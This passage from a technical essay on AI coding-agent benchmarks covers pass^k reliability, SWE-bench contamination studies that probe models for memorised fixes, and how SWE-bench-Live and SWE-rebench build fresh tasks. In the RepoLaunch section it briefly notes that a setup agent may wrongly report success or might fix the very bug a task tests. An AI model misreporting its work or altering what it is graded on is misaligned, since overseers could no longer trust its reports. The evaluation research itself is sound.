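When attempts share conditions, an agent is therefore more likely to succeed every time, and less likely to succeed at least once, than if the attempts were independent. Suppose a refund agent works perfectly on four days out of five, but on the fifth a change in the order system's date format makes it miscalculate every deadline. It averages 80%. Its chance of handling eight refunds correctly on a given day is 0.8, compared with 0.17 for the erratic agent, but on the bad day every customer gets a wrong answer and retrying doesn't help.

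A benchmark can miss this risk entirely if a tester runs all eight attempts on one afternoon with the same versions of the model and tools, because the attempts sample only one set of conditions. All eight may have the same result without showing what will happen after the next update. Repeating the tests on different days and after each change would catch more of these failures. A pass^k well above Rᵏ for a single task would suggest that the results of its runs share a cause.

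Repeated runs also cover little of the variety in real requests. In τ-bench, every attempt at a task uses the same private instruction and the same starting database. Eight attempts at Mei Davis's task, for example, all concern the same water bottle. For their main results, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so much of the variation came from the customer's wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises τ-bench for this, because in real use people phrase requests differently, services fail intermittently and data formats change.

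Rabanser and colleagues tested some of that variety. They had GPT-4o reword each task's instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. Most models handled the tool failures and format changes well, but rewording affected some much more than others. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its normal success rate after rewording, while GPT-5.5 kept all of its. These results are encouraging, but rewording doesn't change what the user wants, so the tests provide little evidence about how models handle requests that no task author thought of.

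Mistakes in other parts of the test also lower an agent's pass^k. If the simulated customer ruined 2% of conversations at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 85%. Testers should therefore check failed runs for simulator mistakes before they call an agent unreliable, especially when k is large.

On the easiest benchmarks, the average score nearly determines how consistently an agent succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 99.3% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. If its runs were independent, its pass^8 must be between about 94.5% and 99.3%, however its failures were spread across tasks. For GPT-5.5, which averaged 37.4% in banking, the same calculation gives a range from almost zero to 37.4%. Repeated runs are therefore most informative on tasks that agents still often fail.

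## Contamination: what it is, how it is detected and what it does to scores

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's tasks, solutions or close derivatives. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its issues and fixes were public on GitHub before the benchmark existed, and developers commonly train models on code from GitHub. An agent that has memorised a task's solution may pass that task on every attempt, so repeated runs cannot distinguish memory from skill.

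### Five kinds of exposure

Researchers use "contamination" for five situations that affect scores differently:

- The model has seen the issue text. It has met the problem before but still has to solve it.
- The model has seen the fix, perhaps in the pull request, in a copy of the benchmark or in the project's current code. It may be able to write the answer without working it out.
- The model knows the repository and its later releases. It knows where Django keeps its login code, for example, and which features Django added in later versions.
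- The model has trained on many tasks of the same format. It has practised turning issues into small patches that pass tests, though on other issues.
- The agent finds the answer inside the test environment during a run, which is a fault in the test's set-up and does not depend on the model's training.

Contamination in the strict sense means that the model has already seen the issue or its fix. Familiarity with the repository is partly a real skill, since a programmer who works on Django also benefits from knowing Django. But knowledge of later releases gives the model information that a programmer fixing a new bug couldn't have, because the release notes describing the fix haven't been written yet.

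Some issues contain their own solution, which is a separate problem. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check in which Aleithan and colleagues found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches. Every agent can read the issue, so this doesn't favour a model that saw the task in training. But it makes contamination harder to detect, because an agent that copies a suggested fix will also produce something close to the gold patch.

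### The argument against SWE-bench Verified

The claim that contamination inflates scores rests on four steps:

1. The model can recite the fix.
2. Therefore, it saw the fix in training.
3. Seeing the fix raised its score.
4. Therefore, the score overstates its skill.

There is good evidence that models can recite the fixes for some tasks and must have seen them before. There is also some evidence that having seen a fix helps models pass, but nobody has established how many points this adds to their scores.

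### How OpenAI questioned three models

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, `django__django-14725`, the hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`. The issue does not explicitly ask for this parameter, so a model without prior knowledge of it would have had to guess the name. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a reference to an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, which was still in development in the agent's copy of the code.

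To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. It could change the model's instructions, reword the question or write the opening words of the reply for the model to continue. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". Another judge model checked the strong cases to confirm that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. OpenAI's researchers then manually reviewed the examples they published.

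| Model | What the question gave away | What the model recited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and most of the issue's title | The file, the method and the two lines that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and the purpose of the fix | The file, the function, a comment and the code below it, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID only | The problem and both changed lines, with their line numbers |

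Gemini's answer is the clearest evidence that a model had seen a fix. Its task concerns the pattern that Django uses to check usernames. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames with a line break at the end. The fix replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. A programmer could work that out from the issue, but Gemini had only the ID, `django__django-11099`. It could not have produced the fix from that ID unless it had seen the two together.

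The other two examples are weaker. GPT-5.2's two lines are the login check that Augustin had suggested, so the model could have learned them from the bug report rather than from the fix. It also put them in the wrong place, although OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch.

Claude Opus 4.5 recited lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted these lines, so they had been in the old version of the file, and the question had already revealed that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. The model had clearly memorised part of the repository, but its answer doesn't show that it had seen the fix.

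OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks with strong evidence of contamination or an estimate of the effect on scores. Persistent questioning may also extract more from a model than it recalls during a normal run. OpenAI used models without extended reasoning for the probe, so the results may not apply exactly to the reasoning models that set the highest scores.

The same probe found rarer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch from it. These results were one reason OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because of faulty tasks rather than new evidence of contamination.

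*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the kind of count that OpenAI left out. Human experts showed each model the task ID and a few pieces of the issue, revealed more each round, and checked its answers for correct details that the prompt had not contained. Every model tested recalled something specific on more than 65% of Verified tasks, and part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it might sometimes have worked out from the issue.

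### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Recall tests are more informative when they compare the benchmark with similar material. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models an issue and the name of its repository, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file edited by the gold patch. They also tested the models on 200 other SWE-bench tasks, 217 mostly newer issues from the same repositories, and 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch.

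In a second test, they gave models the issue and the faulty file with the relevant functions removed, and asked for the missing functions. They measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also appeared in the original developers' fixed code.

| Tasks | Correct file named | Highest overlap with the original function |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 28.7% |
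| Newer issues, same repositories | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Other popular repositories | at most 53% | 13.9% |

Liang and colleagues interpret these results to mean that models have learned more about SWE-bench's repositories than about other popular ones, and that within those repositories they have learned the most about the benchmark's own tasks. The pattern remained after they excluded issues containing a file path or an import statement that could give the answer away, which made up about a quarter of each of these sets.

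The difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench may also arise because OpenAI built Verified by removing tasks with vague issues, and a clear description makes it easier to guess the right file. The drop on other repositories could also come partly from how those projects organise their files. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that comparing an older benchmark with a newer one changes the tasks as well as the exposure, so a gap in scores can't isolate the effect of memory. Clearer descriptions are a weaker explanation for the large drop in function overlap on newer issues, since even a clear issue rarely includes the developer's exact wording.

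In a third test, Liang and colleagues withheld the issue description, gave models only the code before each changed passage and asked them to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini. Some of these passages may be short enough to guess. A model could also have learned them without training on the benchmark, because a fix usually stays in the project's code and appears in later copies.

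A SWE-bench repository's popularity is a poor guide to how much of it a model saw in training. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to choose which code to show a model, used GitHub stars as a rough measure of how much of a repository the model had probably memorised. It found almost no link between stars and the effect it was studying. But even Astropy, at the low end with about 4,000 stars, is a well-known public project, so comparing these repositories would miss any contamination they all share.

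### Disguising the repository

To test whether familiarity with a repository helps agents pass, Chen and colleagues changed how the repository looks but kept the bug the same. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer converted the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, and the researchers graded the result with the usual hidden tests.

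| Model and tasks | Original repository | Disguised repository | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 new tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. The new tasks came from SWE-rebench, a refreshed benchmark, and postdated the release of GPT-5.4-mini.

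Most of the effect came from changing the names. Renaming alone lowered all three models' scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points, while rewording the issue alone lowered one model's score by 2 points and did not lower the other two. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same patch both times. The extra work went mainly into finding the right code, so the models seem to have depended more on knowing the repository than on remembering the wording of the issue.

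A model can score lower on a disguised repository without having memorised the fix. A human Django expert would also work more slowly if somebody renamed everything in Django. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect on a question-answering test about three repositories outside SWE-bench, where there was no bug to fix. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, although DeepSeek's hardly changed.

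Chen and colleagues used the new tasks to check that the disguise does not itself make the work harder. GPT-5.4-mini's unchanged score supports their view that it does not, but they ran this check on only one model, which solved just 19 of the 110 tasks. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and normal variation between runs could hide a difference of that size.

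### Removing the tasks that look memorised

Developers can search an agent's patches for signs that it memorised the solution. In April 2026, Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the agent had memorised the gold patch. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce and to look for signs such as identical comments. A simpler program also searched for copied comments. Anthropic flagged a task if any attempt by any of the models it compared looked suspicious.

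At Anthropic's main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of Verified, Multilingual and Pro. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, which left at least 9.6 points of its original 13.1-point lead on Verified. Mythos Preview also improved on private benchmarks that were in no training data, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain its gains.

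That conclusion about the difference between the two models is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much exposure inflates both scores. The filter detects copying, so it could miss an agent that remembers a file or a parameter name and writes the rest itself. The flagged tasks were also harder than average for the older models, while Mythos Preview did about as well on them as on the others. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of these harder tasks.

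In one flagged case, the agent developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch at the end and reproduced that patch's helper functions exactly. It would probably have passed without recalling the patch. A copied patch is therefore good evidence of exposure, but it does not prove that the agent needed it to pass.

Original-looking code doesn't prove that an agent had never seen the task, either. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes writing tests and restructuring code, reports that tests written by agents typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the gold versions. It treats this as a sign that agents were not copying, but not as proof that they had never seen the tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes solving a task several times in separate sessions and measuring how much the answers vary. Near-identical answers suggest recall, but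 a two-line fix like the one for Django's usernames would look much the same whoever wrote it.

Developers now attach warnings to some of their scores. According to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro on its launch page for GPT-5.5. On its launch page for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic disclosed that its screens had flagged some tasks and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic still published the full score without identifying the flagged tasks. Ganhotra wants developers to publish a second score on any cleaner subset, which would at least let buyers see how much the full score depends on the flagged tasks.

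### Why the size of the effect is hard to measure

The inflation of a score is the difference between two quantities:

inflation = score of the model − score of the same model trained without exposure

Outsiders can measure a model's score, but not the score it would have had without exposure to the benchmark's tasks. To measure that, a developer would have to remove every copy of the issues and fixes from the training data, including the projects' later code, and train the model again. Researchers instead use newer tasks, disguised repositories or filtered task sets, but each of these changes something besides exposure.

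The amount of inflation also depends on what the model could have done unaided. If it can recite a working fix for a share r of the tasks, and would have solved a share s of those anyway, then full use of its memory adds:

inflation = r × (1 − s)

Suppose r is 18%, close to Chen and colleagues' figure for recall of patches or tests. Exposure adds 5.4 points if the model would have solved 70% of those tasks anyway, but only 0.9 if it would have solved 95%, so the same recall raises a stronger model's score less. These figures are only illustrative, because recalling part of a patch is not always enough to pass, and remembering a file name can help even when the model can't recite the fix.

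In one case outside coding, Anthropic found that exposure seems to have added little or nothing to scores. Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, appeared in Anthropic's training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 of the questions so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest value instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. A similar test for SWE-bench would need new bugs with new fixes and tests, which are much harder to write.

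Exposure matters most on tasks where the issue doesn't contain enough information to pass the tests. If exposure explains all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes, it accounts for 6.2 points of the model's score on 500 tasks, but OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them. OpenAI also audited the tests and judged about 82 tasks in Verified extremely difficult or impossible as written. Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 of the 500, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. It may have seen the solutions or guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or some of the tasks may be fairer than the reviewers thought.

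Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two older collections of short programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap probably reflects difficulty, since an exercise that resembles a lot of existing code is likely to be an ordinary one.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark and no longer mean better programming. Its probe supports the first two steps of the argument, and the `edit_only` case supports the third. But OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the effect on scores, which is needed to support a claim about the overall trend. Anthropic's filtered results are evidence against OpenAI's conclusion for at least one large gain. A safer conclusion is that Verified scores are probably too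 high by an unknown amount, which may differ between models. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, even when their scores are far below 100%.

### τ-bench and practice on simulated desks

τ-bench's tasks and answer keys are public too, so a model may have memorised them. This should be easier to prove than on SWE-bench because τ-bench's customers, orders and prices are invented. A model may infer from an issue that a login bug is in Django's login code, but it can't infer what Mei Davis paid for her bottle. If it gave the price without access to the database, it must have seen the task or something copied from it.

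Testers could also repeat Yao and colleagues' experiment and remove the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o did poorly on the airline tasks without it, so that model could not have remembered much of the airline's rules. A current model that still scored well without the policy would give more reason to suspect contamination. Testers could also change the rules, as Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues did for their later benchmark. A model that repeated the old baggage allowance would then be wrong.

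Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect because the model has no memorized answer to repeat. Developers can generate large numbers of simulated service desks and train models on them. The small LOGIGEN model, trained on such generated tasks, scored 20 points higher in retail than GPT-4o had in 2024. SWE-bench's method of turning pull requests into tasks can also supply practice material for coding agents.

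Such training can teach skills that any company would want, such as getting a customer's agreement before making a change and collecting every item before filing an exchange. It can also teach habits that work only in the simulation. A model might learn that every request has only one correct ending, or that customers give their full name and postcode as soon as it asks. τ-bench rewards both equally. Testing a model with human customers before and after training would show how much of the improvement is useful outside the simulator.

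## Fresh issues: SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench

A model can't have memorised the fix for a bug that nobody had reported when its training data was collected, so SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, and SWE-rebench, from the cloud-computing company Nebius, keep adding tasks based on recent issues. Like SWE-bench, they build tasks from merged pull requests with an issue and tests.

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench both had to automate the slowest part of SWE-bench's construction, getting old code to run. Doing this by hand for SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 training tasks, took more than 200 hours. Multi-SWE-bench took 68 annotators about a year. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft used language models to do this work for SWE-bench-Live, and Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) did the same in *SWE-rebench*.

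### How SWE-bench-Live makes tasks

Zhang and colleagues began in April 2025 with the 8,577 GitHub repositories that were written mainly in Python and had more than 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity. They kept those with more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks (copies made by other users) and at least 60% Python code. That left 3,316 repositories, of which 2,609 had a valid open-source licence. From those 2,609, they collected pull requests that resolved an issue created since January 2024 and changed the project's tests.

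A tool called RepoLaunch then builds a separate environment for each task:

1. A language model picks out the files most likely to explain how to install the project, such as its README.
2. The model chooses a base image, a ready-made container with a suitable version of Python.
3. A setup agent works at a command line inside the container. It installs packages, runs the project's tests, reads the errors and tries again, and it can search the web for help.
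4. A checking agent works out the test command and runs it. If tests fail, it sends the results back to the setup agent.
5. Once the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container, so that every later run starts from the same state.

The checking agent is needed because a setup agent may wrongly report success. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the tool. A manual check of 100 environments that its checking agent had approved found two incomplete, both of which the next stage caught. The newer version accepts an environment if most tests pass, including those for the project's core functions. By default, it gives the setup agent no file-editing tool, because the agent might otherwise fix the bug that the task is about.

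A project from early 2024 may list the libraries it needs without specifying versions. Python's installer, pip, then fetches the newest ones, which may no longer work with the old code. RepoLaunch therefore connects pip to a substitute package index that lists only versions released by the date of the task's base commit.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues ran the tests with and without the gold patch and kept a task only if it had at least one fail-to-pass test. They repeated this several times and dropped every task whose results varied, because a test that fails at random could reject a correct patch. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. A month later, the benchmark had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories, according to its website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025).

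### How SWE-rebench makes tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues started from about 450,000 pull requests in more than 30,000 permissively licensed repositories, each with more than 75% Python code. They kept merged pull requests that resolved exactly one issue, changed both tests and other code, and touched no more than 15 files. The issue also had to be longer than ten characters. About 153,400 candidates remained.

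SWE-rebench grouped tasks by the project's version number rather than building an environment for every task. It treated 1.2.3 and 1.2.7 as the same version because developers rarely change dependencies between such small releases. For each group, the language model Qwen2.5-72B read the installation files and wrote a recipe, a structured list of the Python version, the packages and the commands for installing and testing the project. A script then ran the recipe, and if it failed, the model used the error log to revise it. The model could write up to three recipes per task.

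This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. In a trial on 18 tasks, trying one recipe per task worked for six tasks, trying three worked for eight, and trying ten worked for nine. An interactive agent similar to RepoLaunch's succeeded on eight but used far more computation.

Li and colleagues later put RepoLaunch's success rate on Python projects at 79%, for $0.65 per attempt, and SWE-rebench's at 20% to 30%, for $0.10. They tested RepoLaunch on repositories from established benchmarks, which may be easier to install than the average project. Even at a 79% success rate, RepoLaunch costs more per working environment, at about $0.82 compared with $0.33 to $0.50 for SWE-rebench's recipes. But the recipes leave out most projects that are awkward to install, so SWE-rebench may underrepresent them.

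Badertdinov and colleagues then ran the tests before and after the gold patch, as in SWE-bench, but they also dropped a task if any of these tests failed after the patch. They recorded the exact version of every installed package so that others could rebuild the environment. This left 21,336 tasks, about 14% of the candidates, from 3,468 repositories. Most are meant for training agents. The first version of the benchmark used 294 tasks from 169 repositories.

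### Automatic quality labels

The 21,000 tasks are too many to review by hand, so Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict how the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified would label them. It labels each task for difficulty, clarity of the issue and fairness of the tests. They checked it against 413 human labels in each of these three categories. The third column below gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, calculated from the same data.

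| What the label should detect | Accuracy | Always choosing the common answer | Share of such tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task takes more than an hour | 81% | 76% | 71% |
| Issue is unclear | 79% | 80% | 20% |
| Tests may reject correct solutions | 67% | 56% | 42% |

The difficulty label is useful, but the clarity label is no more accurate than assuming every issue is clear, and it misses four in five unclear issues. The fairness label misses more than half of the tasks with unfair tests. Badertdinov and colleagues publish the labels so that users can filter the tasks, and they acknowledge that some remaining tasks may be unsolvable. Many faulty tasks are likely to get through this filtering.

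SWE-bench-Live later added its own filter, in which a language model rejects a task if the tests require something the issue doesn't mention or if the issue gives away the solution. Li and colleagues cite a precision of 92% against the human labels for Verified. Precision is the share of the filter's positive verdicts that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many cases the filter missed.

### One scaffold, five runs and a date flag

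Anyone can submit results to SWE-bench-Live, but the SWE-rebench team runs all the tests for its leaderboard itself. Each model gets the same simple scaffold and prompts, with a context limit of 128,000 tokens if it can handle that many. At first, models had to write their commands as plain text even if they supported tool calls. The team's method page, SWE-rebench, describes a second version of the scaffold that uses tool calls.

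A common scaffold still suits some models better than others. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model built for programming, resolved only 3.2% of tasks from March and April 2025. It often invented the environment's replies or repeated the same formatting error until the run ended. The step limit also affects scores. When the team doubled the maximum number of steps from 80 to 160 in September 2025, the score of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort rose from 36.3% to 38.3%.

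Each model attempts the whole set five times. The team publishes the average resolved rate, its run-to-run error and pass@5. It also marks a result in red if any task predates the model's release. This rule is stricter than one based on the training cutoff, which usually comes months earlier, and it doesn't depend on developers disclosing their cutoffs. For example, all tasks from February 2026 count as possibly exposed for GPT-5.4, which is dated March 5.

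Even on a fresh task, an agent with web access could look up the fix, which is already on GitHub when the test takes place. According to the leaderboard site, SWE-rebench (2026), the team turns off web search in Claude Code and Codex. Junie, another coding product, had no such setting, so the team checked by hand that its runs had not used the web beyond the task's original repository.

### The gap in 2025

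The first results showed a large gap between old and new tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold and found that it resolved 43.20% of SWE-benchVerified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Using the same settings for both was important because the best published scores on Verified were already above 60%, often with many more attempts or steps, and comparing those with Live would have greatly exaggerated the gap. The 24-point difference, on sets of 500 and 1,319 tasks, is far too big to be chance.

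Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven models on Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025:

| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Share of Verified score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 76% |
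| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65% |

Both teams suggested that the models had overfitted to SWE-bench or had seen its tasks in training. But the new tasks also come from different projects, involve different fixes and received less human checking, and each of these differences could lower scores without contamination.

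### Did the models remember the old tasks?

Zhang and colleagues plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on Live by quarter, from early 2024 to early 2025, and found only modest changes, with a slight dip in the last quarter of 2024 and a recovery in the first quarter of 2025. They do not give the model's training cutoff, but this version is dated February 19, 2025, so its training data must have ended before then, probably some months earlier. The model could have seen many of the fixes from early 2024 and few of those from early 2025, yet it did about equally well on both. If it had depended on remembered fixes, it should have done worse on issues that appeared after its training data ended.

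This is good evidence that having a fix somewhere on GitHub did little to help the model on Live, but weaker evidence that the same is true of Verified. Verified's fixes are older, and copies of the benchmark with its solutions had been circulating since 2023, so a model may have been trained on them many more times. Models can reproduce some of Verified's fixes from memory, which nobody has shown for Live.

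SWE-rebench allows a similar comparison between tasks from January 2025 and tasks from March and April. Nine of the 13 model configurations scored higher on the later tasks. GPT-4.1 fell the most, from 31.1% to 26.7%, but the published percentages imply that the two groups had only 117 and 105 tasks. With so few tasks, a difference of four points could easily come from the choice of tasks.

### Harder tasks or unfamiliar projects

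Zhang and colleagues also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on projects that SWE-bench had used with its results on other projects. The model resolved 22.96% of Live's 216 tasks from eight SWE-bench repositories and 18.89% of the other 1,103 tasks. The SWE-bench projects are larger, averaging 223,000 lines of code against 68,000, and larger projects are generally harder for agents, so the higher score suggests that familiarity helped. However, the standard error of the difference is about three points, so the four-point advantage may be chance.

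Even if the advantage is real, it explains little of the gap. On new issues from old SWE-bench projects, the model still scored 20 points lower than on Verified. The two sets of projects differ slightly, because Django supplies 46% of the tasks in Verified but none in the first release of Live.

The size of the fixes is a more promising explanation. Gold patches in Live change 103 lines on average, with a median of 24. In Verified the average is about 14, going by Brand and Denain's figures for each band of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, slightly better than its average on Verified. It resolved fewer than 10% of those whose fix touched at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none of those that touched seven or more files. The model would score much lower on a benchmark with many more large fixes even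 if it had never seen either set.

Human screening could also explain a gap this large. GPT-4o's score roughly doubled when OpenAI screened SWE-bench to make Verified, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on Live and Verified differ by a similar ratio. The first release of Live had no comparable human screening. The SWE-rebench team gives the same reason for expecting lower scores on its tasks than on Verified.

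The human reviewers may have removed many of the tasks with large fixes, so these two explanations overlap and their effects can't simply be added. But together they could account for most of the 24-point gap without contamination.

### Why some models fell further than others

The March version of DeepSeek-V3 kept only 54% of its Verified score on fresh tasks, while Qwen2.5-72B kept 82%. Contamination could explain this gap, since its effect should vary with what was in each model's training data. But the gap could also be due to small numbers. Qwen2.5-72B's 9.3% on 105 fresh tasks has a standard error of nearly three points, so the true share it kept could easily be below 60% or above 100%. Differences in difficulty could also contribute. Harder tasks should lower every model's score, but not necessarily in the same proportion, because a weak model that solves only very easy tasks will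 keep most of its score if the new set has just as many of those.

The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 make a better comparison because they are closely related. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks. This may mean that DeepSeek's additional training taught the model something specific to SWE-bench, but it could also be chance. Had the March version improved in the same proportion on both sets, it would have gained only 2.8 points on the fresh tasks. The difference between two models on 105 tasks has a standard error of up to 5.7 points, though it is probably smaller here because related models tend to solve the same tasks. On the tasks from January, the March version scored 2.6 points higher, which is close to the expected gain, but those tasks are older than the March version and its training data may include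 some of them.

The ranking of the seven models also barely changed. The two DeepSeek versions swapped places, as did Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and the other three kept their positions. If contamination had inflated some of these scores much more than others, the ranking should have changed more.

The 2025 results are therefore compatible with some contamination but don't measure it.

### Results in 2026 and tasks in other languages

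SWE-bench-Live expanded to six more language groups in January 2026 and to Windows in March. Li and colleagues published counts for each stage of the process. The middle column of this table gives the sum of their figures for C/C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript/TypeScript and Rust.

| Stage | Python, mid-2025 | Six other language groups | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,200 | 8,100 | 600 |
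| Passed the language-model filter | 693 | 3,320 | 322 |
| RepoLaunch built the project | 528 | 2,698 | 227 |
| RepoLaunch could rebuild it and read its test results | – | 2,418 | 182 |
| Had at least one fail-to-pass test | 100 | 1,077 | 65 |

Environment building is no longer the main obstacle. RepoLaunch built about 80% of the projects in the six language groups, at an average cost of $1.70 per task, and most losses came from the filter and the final check. Li and colleagues attribute the losses at the final check largely to pull requests without a fail-to-pass test. When they ran RepoLaunch on tasks from established benchmarks, which all have such tests, 92% of the tasks that reached the final check passed it.

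In languages such as Rust, a program must compile before its tests can run. Li and colleagues count a test as fail-to-pass even if it didn't compile before the fix. This rule is reasonable when the old code was broken, but it also admits tests that call a function created by the fix. Jimenez and colleagues tried to keep such tests out of SWE-bench, and SWE-bench-Live relies on the language-model filter to exclude them.

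Li and colleagues tested six models in several scaffolds on these tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average of 35.8%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 30.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 28.5%. The best combination for each group was:

| Tasks | Best model and scaffold | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|
| Java | GPT-5.5 in SWE-agent | 50.0% |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | GPT-5.5 in SWE-agent | 47.5% |
| C# | GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro in SWE-agent | 44.9% |
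| Go | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 43.8% |
| C/C++ | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands or SWE-agent | 43.8% |
| Rust | Gemini 3 Flash in SWE-agent | 37.5% |
| Windows | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Win-agent | 30.0% |

The choice of scaffold made little difference, as SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenHands averaged within two points of one another. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better in languages with more training data, but the tasks in each language come from different projects, which may explain the differences between languages just as well.

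GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on Verified in Vals AI's tests, more than twice its average here. This comparison is even less informative than those from 2025, because the languages, scaffolds and step limits all differ. Some of these tasks are also not fresh for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, because they date from July and August 2025.

Scores on SWE-rebench are higher. The leaderboard's results for February 2026, which the team last updated in April, cover 57 Python tasks from 46 repositories:

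| Model | Resolved rate | Run-to-run error | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 0.66 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 64.4% | 1.85 | 73.7% |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 0.86 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 62.8% | 1.79 | 70.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.7% | 0.74 | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.3% | 0.76 | 75.4% |

SWE-rebench has since added other languages. Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks* describes an update with tasks in Python, Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models with 62.9% and a pass@5 of 81.1%. The article also reports that the model passed tasks "in all five languages" 39.6% of the time, but this is more likely to be the share of tasks it solved in all five runs, since each task is normally in one language.

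### What a batch of 50 tasks can show

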